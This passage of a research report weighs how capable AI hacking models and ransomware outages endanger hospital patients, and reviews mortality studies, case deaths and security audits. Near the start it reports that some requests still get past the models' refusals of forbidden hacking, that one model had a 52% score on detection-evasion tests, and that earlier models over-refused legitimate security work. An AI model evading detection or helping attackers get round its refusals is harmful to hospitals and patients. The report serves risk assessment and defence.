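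*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, is a little more reassuring. It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model didn't manage to attack fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on tests of evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it had improved at finding and using flaws. If those tests are a fair guide to how well a model avoids detection, a hospital that watches its network closely would still have a good chance of catching an AI intruder.

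### Safeguards and open models

The public can't use the models in the form AISI tested. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the released model refused 91.5% of test requests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a patient criminal can keep trying. OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much help an attacker would get.

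Safeguards of this kind don't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. If the same gap applied to attacks on whole networks, criminals could have a free model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. The gap may be longer for these attacks, because completing a long attack is harder than doing its separate parts. But a hospital that buys an AI scan reader now will probably use it for years, so even a year or two's delay in criminals' access wouldn't help the hospital for long.

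### AI for defenders, and the time hospitals need

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and they have legitimate access to their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because ordinary versions had been refusing legitimate security work. OpenAI had just delayed the release of Astra because of its hacking ability, which gave defenders some extra time. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the UK government describes its trials of advanced models for protecting public bodies.

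In a short exercise, AISI staff used AI models to look for faults in the set-up of their own cloud systems. They found some and made the systems safer. The methods that took more human work, either in preparing the tests or in directing the models, gave clearer and more useful results. AISI employs specialists who could do that work, but many hospitals don't, and McGlave and colleagues point out that rural hospitals are especially short of IT staff. They also cite a survey in which the average hospital spent less than a tenth of its IT budget on security.

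Hospitals are also slow to fix the faults they find, for some good reasons. A hospital can't always take a scanner out of service when an update appears, and it may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes anything. If Choi and colleagues are right about heart attack care, security changes made in a hurry could harm patients. A hospital might need months to close all the routes it could find with a capable model, while an attacker with the same model needs only one that works and perhaps a day to find it.

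Over the next few years, this will probably help attackers more against hospitals than against banks or software companies, which can update their systems faster. In the longer run it may favour defenders, if suppliers use AI to remove flaws before they sell their products. Hospitals can reduce the near-term risk by isolating machines they can't update and having someone watch the network at night.

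Cheap attacks could also change which hospitals are in danger. Small rural hospitals may have had few attacks partly because the likely ransom didn't justify weeks of skilled work. When an attempt costs $168, even a small ransom could justify it. Criminals still have to negotiate a payment and launder the money, so the cost of extortion wouldn't fall as far as the cost of breaking in. Still, the low attack rate at critical access hospitals is probably the part of the record that managers should rely on least.

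The national count of attacks hasn't shown any such change. The Health Management Academy counted eight care-disrupting attacks up to September 2026, which doesn't suggest a surge, but its count ended before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A large change would show up fairly quickly. If the average doubled from 14 attacks a year to 28, a typical year's total would be one that the old rate would produce by chance less than once in a thousand years. A 25% rise could go unnoticed for several years.

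A single hospital would get no such warning from its own experience. If its risk of attack rose from 1% a year to 5%, its chance of at least one attack in ten years would go from nearly 10% to 40%. Even at the higher risk, it would have a 77% chance of getting through the first five years without one.

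## Deaths among patients in attacked hospitals

The argument's third premise is that outages harm patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* is the best test of this so far. In it, McGlave and colleagues matched the attacks in the THREAT database to patients' hospital bills. They released a working paper in 2023 and published a revised version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026. The two versions give different figures for deaths, and news reports from 2023 and 2024 use those from the working paper.

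Hospitals provide a lot of treatment that doesn't make patients healthier, as Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023), so a hospital that did a bit less for a week or two after an attack might have no extra deaths. Earlier studies of disrupted care had mixed results. The working paper cites one study in which heart patients got less intensive treatment during national cardiology meetings, with no effect on deaths, and another in which deaths rose sharply during nurses' strikes.

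### Less care during an attack

The bills came from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They cover every admission, emergency visit and outpatient visit that Medicare pays for directly. The researchers counted these weekly at the hospitals hit in 74 attacks, starting five weeks before each attack, and compared the counts with those at other hospitals over the same weeks.

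The number of patients fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). A separate study found a slower decline after eight attacks that disrupted 15 California hospitals between 2014 and 2020 (Medical Xpress, 2024). Emergency visits and admissions fell by about 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and took up to eight weeks to return to normal. With only eight attacks, one or two unusual ones could account for the different timing.

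According to the working paper, attacked hospitals treated 26.2% fewer emergency patients who came by ambulance in the first week. The fall in admissions came entirely from unplanned ones. Heart attacks, strokes and sepsis normally made up 14.8% of admissions, and that share dropped by 1.71 percentage points. The number of clinicians at work didn't change.

Medicare revenue fell by 19 to 41%, depending on the part of the hospital, which was more than the fall in patient numbers. Medicare sets its own prices, so the remaining patients either had less treatment or had conditions that needed less.

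Imaging revenue fell 44.1% in the first week, the largest drop among the eight types of outpatient service. Much clinical AI is used in imaging, so scan-reading software would have had far less to read. Because the figure covers only outpatient revenue, it doesn't show how many urgent head scans doctors had to do without. But it fits the account of an employee at Universal Health Services, a large hospital chain, who said during an attack in 2020 that doctors couldn't get at X-rays or CT scans.

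### Comparing patients already in hospital

Measuring deaths is harder than counting visits because an attack changes which patients come in. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere, a hospital's death rate could fall even while its care gets worse. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital on the day the attack was discovered, since they had been admitted before the hospital knew of it.

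Neprash used two imaginary patients when she explained the comparison in an interview with Tradeoffs. José and Gabriel enter the same hospital at about the same time. José's stay ends before the attack, but Gabriel is still there when the computers go down. If the attack is dangerous, Gabriel should be more likely to die in hospital than José.

But Gabriel is probably sicker to begin with. Suppose a hospital admits ten people a day, of whom nine stay for two days and one stays for 20. On any given day, it has 18 short-stay patients and 20 long-stay patients. Long-stay patients are a tenth of admissions but more than half of the patients present. People who need 20 days in hospital are usually more seriously ill, so the patients present on any given day will die more often than the average admitted patient, with or without an attack.

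To allow for this, the researchers looked at patients on the same dates in hospitals that weren't under attack. Neprash called these patients Josephina and Gabriela. Gabriela is sicker than Josephina for the same reason that Gabriel is sicker than José, so the gap between the women shows how much of the gap between the men is unrelated to ransomware.

In an invented example, 3 in 100 patients like Josephina and 6 in 100 like Gabriela die at unaffected hospitals. At attacked hospitals, 3 in 100 patients like José and 7 in 100 like Gabriel die. The gap is 3 percentage points at unaffected hospitals and 4 at attacked ones, so the attack accounts for 1 point. This is the difference-in-differences method, applied to patients rather than to whole hospitals.

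In the appendix to the published version, McGlave and colleagues show that even at the comparison hospitals, the death rate was 2.77 percentage points higher among patients present on the day of an attack than among earlier patients. Without the comparison, that entire difference would have looked like harm from ransomware.

The researchers used two sets of comparison hospitals. The first set were in the same state as the attacked hospital but in a different referral region, the area within which patients travel for specialist care. This excluded nearby hospitals that might be overloaded with diverted patients. The second set were themselves attacked at least five weeks later, so they probably share the traits that make a hospital attractive or vulnerable to criminals. In the working paper, the researchers call the second set less suitable because so many of the attacks happened close together,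 in 2020 and 2021.

### The equation in words

The calculation is a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. With letters added for the quantities to be estimated, it is:

Died = H + T + a × Present + b × Attacked + c × (Present × Attacked) + X + e

- Died is 1 if the patient died in the hospital and 0 otherwise.
- H is a separate constant for each hospital, which allows for lasting differences such as a sicker local population.
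- T allows for the day of the week, the month and the year.
- Present is 1 if the patient was still in hospital when the attack came to light, or on the same date at a comparison hospital. Its multiplier, a, is the extra risk of such patients when there is no attack, the gap between Gabriela and Josephina.
- Attacked is 1 for patients of an attacked hospital. Its multiplier, b, picks up any difference between attacked and comparison hospitals among patients who had left before the attack.
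- Present × Attacked is 1 only for patients like Gabriel. Its multiplier, c, is the estimated effect of the attack.
- X stands for the patient's age, sex, race, chronic conditions and eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and for facts about the stay, such as whether it was planned, whether it involved intensive care and how complex the treatment was.
- e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

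The researchers calculated the uncertainty by attack rather than by patient, because 74 attacks are at most 74 independent events, however many admissions there are.

The estimate of c is right only if the gap between patients present and patients already gone would have been the same at attacked hospitals without an attack. If criminals struck when hospitals were already struggling, the estimate would include deaths that would have happened anyway. The researchers checked ten features of each hospital in the week before its attack, including its death rate, and none predicted when in the year the attack came. The timing isn't completely random, though. Karen Sprenger, a ransom negotiator, told Tradeoffs that so many cases arrive at the end of the week that her firm talks of "Forensic Fridays". Comparison patients spend the same weekend in hospital, so this shouldn't distort the result.

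Differences between the hospitals are a more serious worry. In 2019, the attacked hospitals averaged 3,334 Medicare admissions, and 3.1% of their patients died in hospital. The comparison hospitals in the published version averaged 2,775 admissions, and 2.7% of their patients died in hospital. A higher death rate alone doesn't distort the result, because the subtraction removes it. But a larger hospital may keep more very ill people for weeks, which would widen the gap between patients present and patients gone even without an attack.

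Two results count against this explanation. Using the hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, which should resemble the attacked hospitals more closely, gives a slightly larger effect. Adjusting for how ill patients were also makes little difference. With the same-state hospitals, the full set of adjustments removed the 2.77-point gap at the comparison hospitals but changed the estimated effect of the attack only from 1.18 points to 1.27.

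### The working paper and the published version

| | Working paper (2023) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patient numbers, first week | 17–25% | 17–24% |
| Rise in hospital deaths, compared with same-state hospitals | 0.77 points (20.7%) | 1.27 points (34%) |
| Rise in hospital deaths, compared with hospitals attacked later | 1.2 points (36.0%) | 1.40 points (38%) |
| Admissions in the same-state comparison | 1,719,465 | 278,301 |

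Both published estimates would be very unlikely to arise by chance if attacks had no effect, but the size of the rise is uncertain. Based on the margins of error in the appendix, the true rise could plausibly be about 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, or roughly 11% to a little over 60% in relative terms.

The working paper's same-state estimate of 0.77 points was statistically weaker. Its P value was 0.07, so a difference at least that large would turn up about 7 times in 100 even if attacks had no effect on deaths. Researchers conventionally want fewer than 5. The published estimate passes a much stricter test because it is larger, though it is no more precise.

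The most likely reason is a change in the comparison hospitals. The working paper used every general hospital in the state outside the attacked hospital's region, while the published version used a smaller group matched to the attacked hospitals. Matching is a sensible improvement, since the original group included many small rural hospitals. But the change seems to have raised the estimate by about two-thirds, so the exact percentage should not be relied on too heavily. The estimate that used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group changed much less between versions.

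A few big attacks don't explain the finding. When the researchers repeated the published analysis without the attacks on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, another multi-hospital system, the estimates fell only to 1.15 and 1.26 points. The evidence is weaker without those attacks, and the 1.15-point estimate is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

In the 31 most severe attacks in McGlave and colleagues' working paper, those in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the hospital death rate rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points. Worse disruption apparently killed more patients, as we would expect if disruption causes the deaths. The rise among Black patients was larger, at 2.20 to 2.27 percentage points.

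People who came in during the first week of an attack also died more often, by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. This is harder to interpret because the hospital had by then begun sending some patients elsewhere. These figures come from the working paper, so they should be compared with its 0.77 and 1.2 points, not with the published 34 to 38%.

### The increase in plain numbers

In the published figures, the average death rate was about 3.7 per 100 patients, and adding the estimated effect of an attack brings it to about 5. That is one extra death for every 71 to 79 Medicare patients who were in the hospital when the attack began. Popular accounts, including SecureWorld (2024), give slightly lower figures, with deaths rising from roughly 3 per 100 patients to 4.

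The percentages overstate the danger to those patients because the researchers divided the extra deaths by the average death rate across the data. Most patients in that average had gone home before the attack. Those still in hospital were sicker, and judging by the gap at comparison hospitals, roughly 6 in 100 of them would have died without an attack. For someone in Gabriel's position, the attack raised the risk of death by perhaps a fifth to a quarter. The number of extra deaths is the same whichever death rate is used.

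The estimated total from 2016 to 2021 was 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients. This range closely matches the published effects, since dividing 69 by 1.27% and 76 by 1.40% gives about 5,430 patients in both cases, which would be the number in the hospitals when the attacks began. An earlier estimate of 42 to 67 deaths fits the working paper's smaller effects in the same way.

The total works out to about one extra death per attack. It probably undercounts the deaths from these attacks, because it leaves out younger patients, older people with private Medicare plans, and anyone who arrived after the attack began. It also covers only the attacks the researchers knew about. But it counts every extra death in hospital as a life lost to the attack, which may not be true.

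Medicare bills don't show what led to the extra deaths. Staff may have missed an allergy, waited too long for a blood result or put off an operation, and each of these would call for a different safeguard. Neprash's team is starting a $2.4 million study of rural hospitals and safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor or uninsured people. It will include a survey of doctors who have worked through attacks (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*). The survey may show which failures did the most harm and which ways of working without computers kept patients safe.

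### Deaths within 30 days

The working paper also counted deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened, and found no similar rise. The estimated increase was 0.17 points compared with same-state hospitals and 0.29 points compared with hospitals attacked later, neither distinguishable from zero. If patients were about 1 point more likely to die before leaving an attacked hospital, it is odd that they were hardly more likely to be dead a month later.

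The two results may not conflict. The 30-day estimates are imprecise, and the true figures could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 1.2 or 1.3, a range that includes the full rise in hospital deaths. The data are therefore compatible both with no extra deaths within 30 days and with all the extra hospital deaths being real.

Another possibility is that the attacks changed where people died. A patient close to death might normally go home or to a hospice for the last few days. Staff without working computers may be unable to arrange this in time, so the patient dies on the ward. The hospital then records one more death, even though the attack didn't shorten the patient's life.

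The attacks may also have brought some deaths forward. If a very frail patient dies in the first week of an attack instead of two weeks later, the hospital records one more death, but the number of deaths within 30 days stays the same. The attack shortened that patient's life, but by less than the phrase "extra death" suggests.

The definition of a 30-day death could also matter. The working paper's text counts the 30 days from discharge, but the notes to its tables count them from admission. Under the second definition, if a patient had been in hospital for four weeks when the attack began and died there a week later, the death would count as a hospital death but not as a 30-day death. Long-stay patients are the most likely to be in hospital on the day of an attack.

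The larger effect in severe attacks doesn't settle the matter, because a severe attack would delay discharges as well as treatment. The 30-day estimates for those attacks were again small and imprecise, at 0.26 and 0.52 points. Counting discharges to hospices during attacks, or deaths over three or six months, would be a better test. The earlier finding of more 30-day deaths among heart attack patients after data breaches doesn't help much either, because few of those breaches involved hacking.

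Neither the abstract nor the appendix of the published version gives a 30-day result for attacked hospitals. An appendix table on neighbouring hospitals mentions 30-day deaths in a note, but its columns cover only deaths in hospital. So the finding of no 30-day rise comes from the working paper, and it would be a mistake to compare it with the published 34 to 38% as if both came from the same analysis.

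The rise in deaths inside attacked hospitals is well supported, but the claim that 69 to 76 people would otherwise have lived much longer is less well supported, because some of them might have died within weeks anyway.

### WannaCry in England

The main study from outside the United States, which covers the WannaCry attack, seems at first to conflict with these findings. WannaCry was ransomware that spread around the world on Friday 12 May 2017 and infected 34 English hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals and other services. Staff lost access to records and to equipment such as MRI scanners, and five trusts diverted ambulances. A security researcher activated a kill switch that evening, which stopped the software from spreading, but the disruption lasted about a week.

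*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used difference-in-differences to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones before, during and after the week of the attack. It found no difference in deaths. Admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6%, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. Emergency department visits fell by 6%, and the trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments.

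The English data cover only deaths in emergency departments, and only for one week. Such deaths are rare, averaging 0.3 a day at each trust. The estimated difference between infected and uninfected trusts was zero, with a margin of 0.1 deaths a day in either direction. An extra 0.1 deaths a day would be an increase of about a third, close to the published American figure, so the data can't rule out a rise of that size even in emergency departments. They don't include deaths on the wards, where the American patients were.

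The attacks also differed. WannaCry reduced admissions by much less than a typical American attack, mainly by delaying planned care. Hospitals that postpone routine operations can move staff to urgent patients, which Ghafur and colleagues mention as a possible reason deaths didn't rise during strikes by English doctors. In the American attacks, only unplanned admissions fell. The American patients were also older, and so more likely to die if their care got worse.

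Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were for patients who might have had cancer, and any effect on those patients would have come much later than May 2017. Some harm may also be missing from the data because staff without working computers couldn't record what happened or report mistakes in the usual way.

*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023), another English study, did find more deaths at the trusts that WannaCry had affected. The study was mainly about hospitals' access to family doctors' records, but it included WannaCry as one of the factors to adjust for. Affected trusts scored about 7 points higher in 2017 on an official index that compares deaths in hospital, or within 30 days of leaving, with the number expected.

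The 7-point difference is too large to be the effect of the WannaCry attack. If 100 on the index stands for the expected number of deaths, 7 points means about 7% more deaths over a whole year. For a week of disruption to cause that many, deaths that week would have had to rise nearly fivefold, and hospitals and families would have noticed. Affected trusts probably had higher death rates already, perhaps because those with less money had both older computers and fewer staff. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that WannaCry caused the difference. Comparing the same trusts in 2016 and 2017 would show how much of it existed before the attack.

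## Harm at neighbouring hospitals and among particular patients

The national estimates of extra deaths come mainly from patients who were already in an attacked hospital when its computers failed. An attack can also harm people outside the hospital. Ambulances may take them further away, or the emergency department they go to may be full of patients diverted from the attacked hospital. People at home can also be harmed if their treatment depends on the hospital's computers.

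### Two emergency departments in San Diego

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit Scripps Health, whose four San Diego hospitals handle about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Staff lost access to the health record and imaging systems, worked on paper and sent ambulances elsewhere. Scripps told NPR (2023) that it had taken its own network down to prevent further damage and brought it back in stages. The disruption lasted four weeks.

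Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, measured the attack's effect on two hospitals that were not themselves attacked. Both belong to the University of California, San Diego, where the researchers worked, and each is less than a mile from a Scripps hospital. The study covers 19,857 emergency visits in three four-week periods.

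| At the two unattacked hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 6,114 | 7,039 | 6,704 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median time in the department, admitted patients | 10 h 14 min | 13 h 42 min | 11 h 20 min |
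| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan, stroke alerts | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

The paper labels its figures for ambulance arrivals and for patients who gave up waiting as averages, but they only make sense as four-week totals. If they are totals, ambulances brought about two-thirds of the additional patients. The share of patients who gave up waiting rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Other hospitals were under pressure too, and the combined hours that hospitals across the county spent turning ambulances away rose from a median of 27 a day to 47.

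Stroke patients waited no longer for scans and treatment, even though confirmed strokes more than doubled and the number of patients who had clot-dissolving drugs or a procedure to remove the clot rose from 7 to 16. The staff seem to have protected the most urgent cases while everyone else waited longer. The stroke times were measured from arrival at the hospital, so they leave out any extra minutes in the ambulance.

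The study has no comparison group, and its figures suggest that the attack didn't cause the whole rise in visits. The daily average went from 218 to 251 during the attack, then fell only to 239 once Scripps had recovered, so nearly two-thirds of the increase outlasted the disruption. Dameff and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal changes or infections could have played a part. The figures for ambulances and strokes are more convincing evidence of the attack's effect, because they dropped back much closer to their earlier levels.

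### Survival after cardiac arrest

*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers the same two hospitals over the same twelve weeks. The hospitals treated 21 cardiac arrests before the attack, 38 during it and 19 afterwards. In the calendar month of May they treated 41, compared with a forecast of 27 (plausible range 17 to 37) based on four years of earlier data.

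Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, 4 of 10 (40%) survived with good brain function before the attack. During it, 1 of 22 did (4.5%), and afterwards 5 of 12 did (42%).

These percentages are very imprecise because there were so few patients. Where 4 out of 10 recovered well, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and where 1 out of 22 did, it could be as high as 23%. The difference between the first two periods is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it would have narrowly missed that standard if one more of the 22 patients had recovered well.

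A comparison that uses all three periods is more reliable. In the eight weeks before and after the attack, 9 of 22 patients recovered with good brain function, compared with 1 of 22 during it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, though the size of the drop remains very uncertain.

The patients may have differed, however. Before the attack, 33% of all cardiac arrests, including those inside the hospitals, began with a rhythm that an electric shock can correct. The share was 21% during the attack and 47% after it. Patients with these rhythms are much more likely to survive. The change wasn't statistically significant. It could be a result of the attack, because a shockable rhythm deteriorates the longer it goes untreated, or diverted ambulances may have brought in a different group of patients. Pham and colleagues lacked complete data on ambulance times,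 whether anyone saw the patient collapse and whether a bystander attempted resuscitation, any of which could affect survival.

The researchers suggest that the attack might have done harm by lengthening ambulance journeys, which could have delayed advanced treatment, or by leaving staff with too many patients. The average number of intensive care patients rose from 66.5 to 77.4, and the number waiting in the emergency department for a bed rose from 14.5 to 25.

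Among patients whose hearts stopped inside the hospitals, 4 of 11 survived with good brain function before the attack, 1 of 16 during it and 4 of 7 after. These patients were already in hospital, so if the decline during the attack is real, crowding or sicker patients would explain it better than longer ambulance journeys. The numbers are again tiny, and the decline could easily be chance.

### Overflow in California and rural areas

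San Diego could be an unusual case, since one attack disabled four hospitals in the same county. Abouk and Powell's study of eight California attacks, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), also covered hospitals near the victims. Those nearby hospitals had up to 7% more emergency visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*. That is about half the rise in San Diego, as one would expect if most attacks displace fewer patients and part of the San Diego increase had other causes. Abouk and Powell counted visits and admissions, so their study can't show whether anyone's health suffered.

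*What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), a study by Neprash's team, found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away for attacked rural hospitals than for attacked urban ones, in both distance and travel time. If a diversion adds five minutes to a city patient's journey, the same multiple would add 20 to 35 minutes to a rural patient's.

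In the first week of an attack, admissions fell by similar proportions at rural and urban hospitals (14.7% and 16.9%), but emergency visits fell less at rural hospitals (10.0%) than at urban ones (19.3%). Perhaps rural patients kept coming because they had nowhere else to go. However, the gap may be due to chance, and the study found the overall effects comparable. It measured the distance to other hospitals but did not test whether longer journeys led to more deaths.

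Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in the small town of Peterborough, New Hampshire, detected network problems on 8 November 2026. DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) reports that ambulances went to other hospitals, while the emergency department stayed open to patients who made their own way there. The hospital postponed major planned operations and paused non-urgent laboratory tests and scans.

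Many of the diverted patients went to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, about 20 miles away. Within days, Cheshire was asking ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could. Monadnock began diverting ambulances on 9 November and was still doing so on 3 December, when Cheshire wanted crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere if it was safe, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). An outage lasting weeks at a 25-bed hospital can therefore strain a larger neighbour.

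McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, reports that the hospital missed its 30 November recovery target and had restored only some smaller internal programs. Federal law enforcement is investigating. The hospital calls the cause a "cyber incident", which may or may not have been ransomware.

### Why the national study found no extra deaths nearby

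McGlave and colleagues also found that the total number of patients across a hospital market barely fell during an attack, so neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients. But they found no rise in deaths at those neighbours, which seems hard to reconcile with the cardiac arrests in San Diego.

The findings differ because the studies followed different patients. The appendix to the published national study covers people who were already in a neighbouring hospital on the day the attack began, just as the main analysis covers those already in attacked hospitals. It therefore shows whether a sudden rush of new patients endangers those already on the wards. It excludes someone whose heart stopped a week into the attack and whose ambulance went to the neighbouring hospital because of the attack.

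The result doesn't rule out some harm even to existing inpatients. At the nearest neighbouring hospitals, their death rate rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, from a normal rate of about 4%. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so the death rate could have risen by about a fifth. Using every hospital in the same referral region gives a tighter estimate, a rise of 0.13 points with an upper limit of about 0.4.

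A study of all patients could also miss a serious effect on a small group. In San Diego, 18 of the 22 people whose hearts stopped outside hospital died. About 13 would have died at the pre-attack survival rate. The same emergency departments admitted 1,722 people in those four weeks, so the roughly five extra deaths come to about 0.3 per 100 admissions. The nearest-neighbour test couldn't have detected a rise of that size even if it had included the diverted patients.

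Some displaced emergency patients may also not have found a bed nearby. McGlave and colleagues found that in the first week of an attack, the share of admissions that were unplanned fell by 1.6 percentage points across the local market, and Medicare's measure of admission complexity fell by about 4%. Neither drop was detectable by the second week. Some of the sickest patients may have gone farther away, or hospitals may have admitted fewer of them.

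There is good evidence that outages cause crowding and delay at neighbouring hospitals, which supports the premise that outages harm patients. The evidence that people died there as a result is weaker, because it comes from one attack and a few dozen patients.

### Patients who depend on computers

Studies of deaths and waiting times miss people whose treatment stops but who are never taken to hospital. Straw, Kumar and colleagues tried to find them in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (September 2026). Their review drew 132 harms from 59 studies of real attacks in 13 countries. The researchers also searched 3,408 health forums on Reddit and found 184 relevant posts by patients and staff, for a total of 316 harms.

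Ransomware attacks appear to put two groups of patients at particular risk. One is people with emergencies such as strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes or hours can be decisive. The other is people whose continuing treatment depends on digital systems and who can deteriorate quickly if it is interrupted.

Cancer patients are the clearest example of the second group. Radiotherapy is given as a planned series of doses, and a gap can give a tumour time to regrow. One of the 59 studies describes five patients in Ireland whose radiotherapy was interrupted by an attack. At another cancer service, visits for chemotherapy and similar infusions initially fell by 63%. Elsewhere, clinicians who lost their chemotherapy software had to reconstruct doses from memory, which risks a toxic error.

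An attack may cut people with diabetes off from the glucose sensors or prescriptions that keep them stable, and if they then become critically ill, the local hospital may be unable to treat them. The review includes a clinician's account of having to transfer such patients. If clinics begin to rely on AI to adjust doses or monitor patients at home, more people will face these risks.

In one study, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% after it. In New Zealand, the number of patients waiting four months for planned surgery rose by 25%. The review also reports that the published national study of deaths found larger effects among patients in intensive care and those with several illnesses.

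The total of 316 includes both injuries that had already happened and disruptions that clinicians on Straw and colleagues' team judged to be a risk to safety, so it isn't a count of injured people. A single harm may be a problem described in a journal article that affected hundreds of patients, or one person's missed prescription reported on Reddit. The researchers say their counts can't show how common or how serious a type of harm is.

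Reports of this kind can alert planners to problems they might not have thought of, such as failures of door-access systems, call bells or blood-product refrigerators. One credible account is enough to put each on a checklist. The reports are much weaker evidence of what caused any harm. The review removed names and locations from the Reddit posts, so readers can't check them against medical records. One post describes an infant who died after staff mistook the mother's heart rate for the baby's on a monitor, but a reader can't tell whether the attack caused the mistake.

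Published studies probably undercount the harms. An attack can disable the formal reporting system too, and some staff wrote on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up.

One of the more rigorous studies in the review compared injured patients' deaths and length of stay in years with and without an attack, and found no difference. Straw and colleagues suggest that such measures may be too coarse to detect harm, which is reasonable because a yearly average can hide a few bad weeks. But the hospital may also have coped well, and the review has no evidence to show which explanation is right.

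The review is also not independent confirmation of the San Diego findings, because Dameff and Tully helped to write it and both San Diego studies are among the 59 it covers.

### Three deaths and the question of cause

In 2023 NPR described most of the evidence of harm from hospital attacks, including deaths, as anecdotal. Three deaths have received unusually close scrutiny, and in each case it is hard to establish what would have happened without the attack.

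In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman in a life-threatening condition had to go to Wuppertal instead, roughly 30 kilometres away, and her treatment began about an hour late. She died, and news outlets around the world reported her as the first person killed by ransomware. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated the case as negligent homicide. After about two months, they concluded that they couldn't show the delay had caused her death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

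The second death followed an attack on Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, in July 2019. A baby girl was born there with severe brain damage and the umbilical cord around her neck, and died nine months later. Her mother sued, arguing that the attack had cut off the screens at the nurses' station that normally display babies' heart rates, so fewer people could notice the warning signs. In text messages that emerged in the case, the obstetrician wrote that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readings. The hospital denied responsibility.

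This account includes a specific failure, a plausible route from that failure to the injury, and a doctor's statement about what she would have done differently. It is stronger than the German case on all three points. However, Straw and colleagues report that the lawsuit was settled, so no court decided whether the attack, a mistake by staff, or both caused the death.

The third case is the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. The attackers disrupted its laboratories without needing to enter the hospitals' own networks. The hospitals couldn't match blood to patients at the normal speed, so they relied on type O, which suits most people, and this contributed to a national shortage. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

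The patient died at King's College Hospital. In 2025 the NHS trust that runs the hospital said its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Of the three deaths, this one has the best-supported link to an attack, because the evidence comes from an official investigation with access to the patient's records. Even so, the patient might still have died if the result had come on time.

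The shortage of proven deaths is weak evidence that attacks rarely kill. If the attack in San Diego did cause five extra deaths among the 22 cardiac arrest patients, about 13 others would have died anyway, and nobody could tell from the medical records which deaths the attack had caused. A statistical study can find excess deaths without identifying the victims, but a prosecutor or court has to decide whether the attack killed a particular patient.

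## Audits of hospital networks and medical devices

The argument's fourth premise is that the networks and devices AI runs on have weaknesses that attackers use to get in. Studies of deaths and delays cover what happens after that. A successful attack reveals such a weakness at one hospital, but someone has to inspect the networks of hospitals that haven't been attacked to find out how common these weaknesses are there.

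### Simulated attacks on three hospitals

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) pays security specialists to attack consenting hospitals. *Audits of the Effectiveness of HHS's Governance* sets out HHS OIG's plan to test ten hospitals. By August 2026, HHS OIG had published results for three, which it doesn't name because of the threat of real attacks.

HHS OIG's *A Large Northeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2025) describes security tests done in May 2022 at a hospital with more than 300 beds. The specialists tried to break into 26 systems reachable from the internet, including 13 web applications, and scanned 255 of the hospital's internet addresses for weaknesses. They also sent employees phishing emails with a link to a fake website, but no one fell for them. A web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests before they reach a website,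 limited or blocked many of the specialists' attacks.

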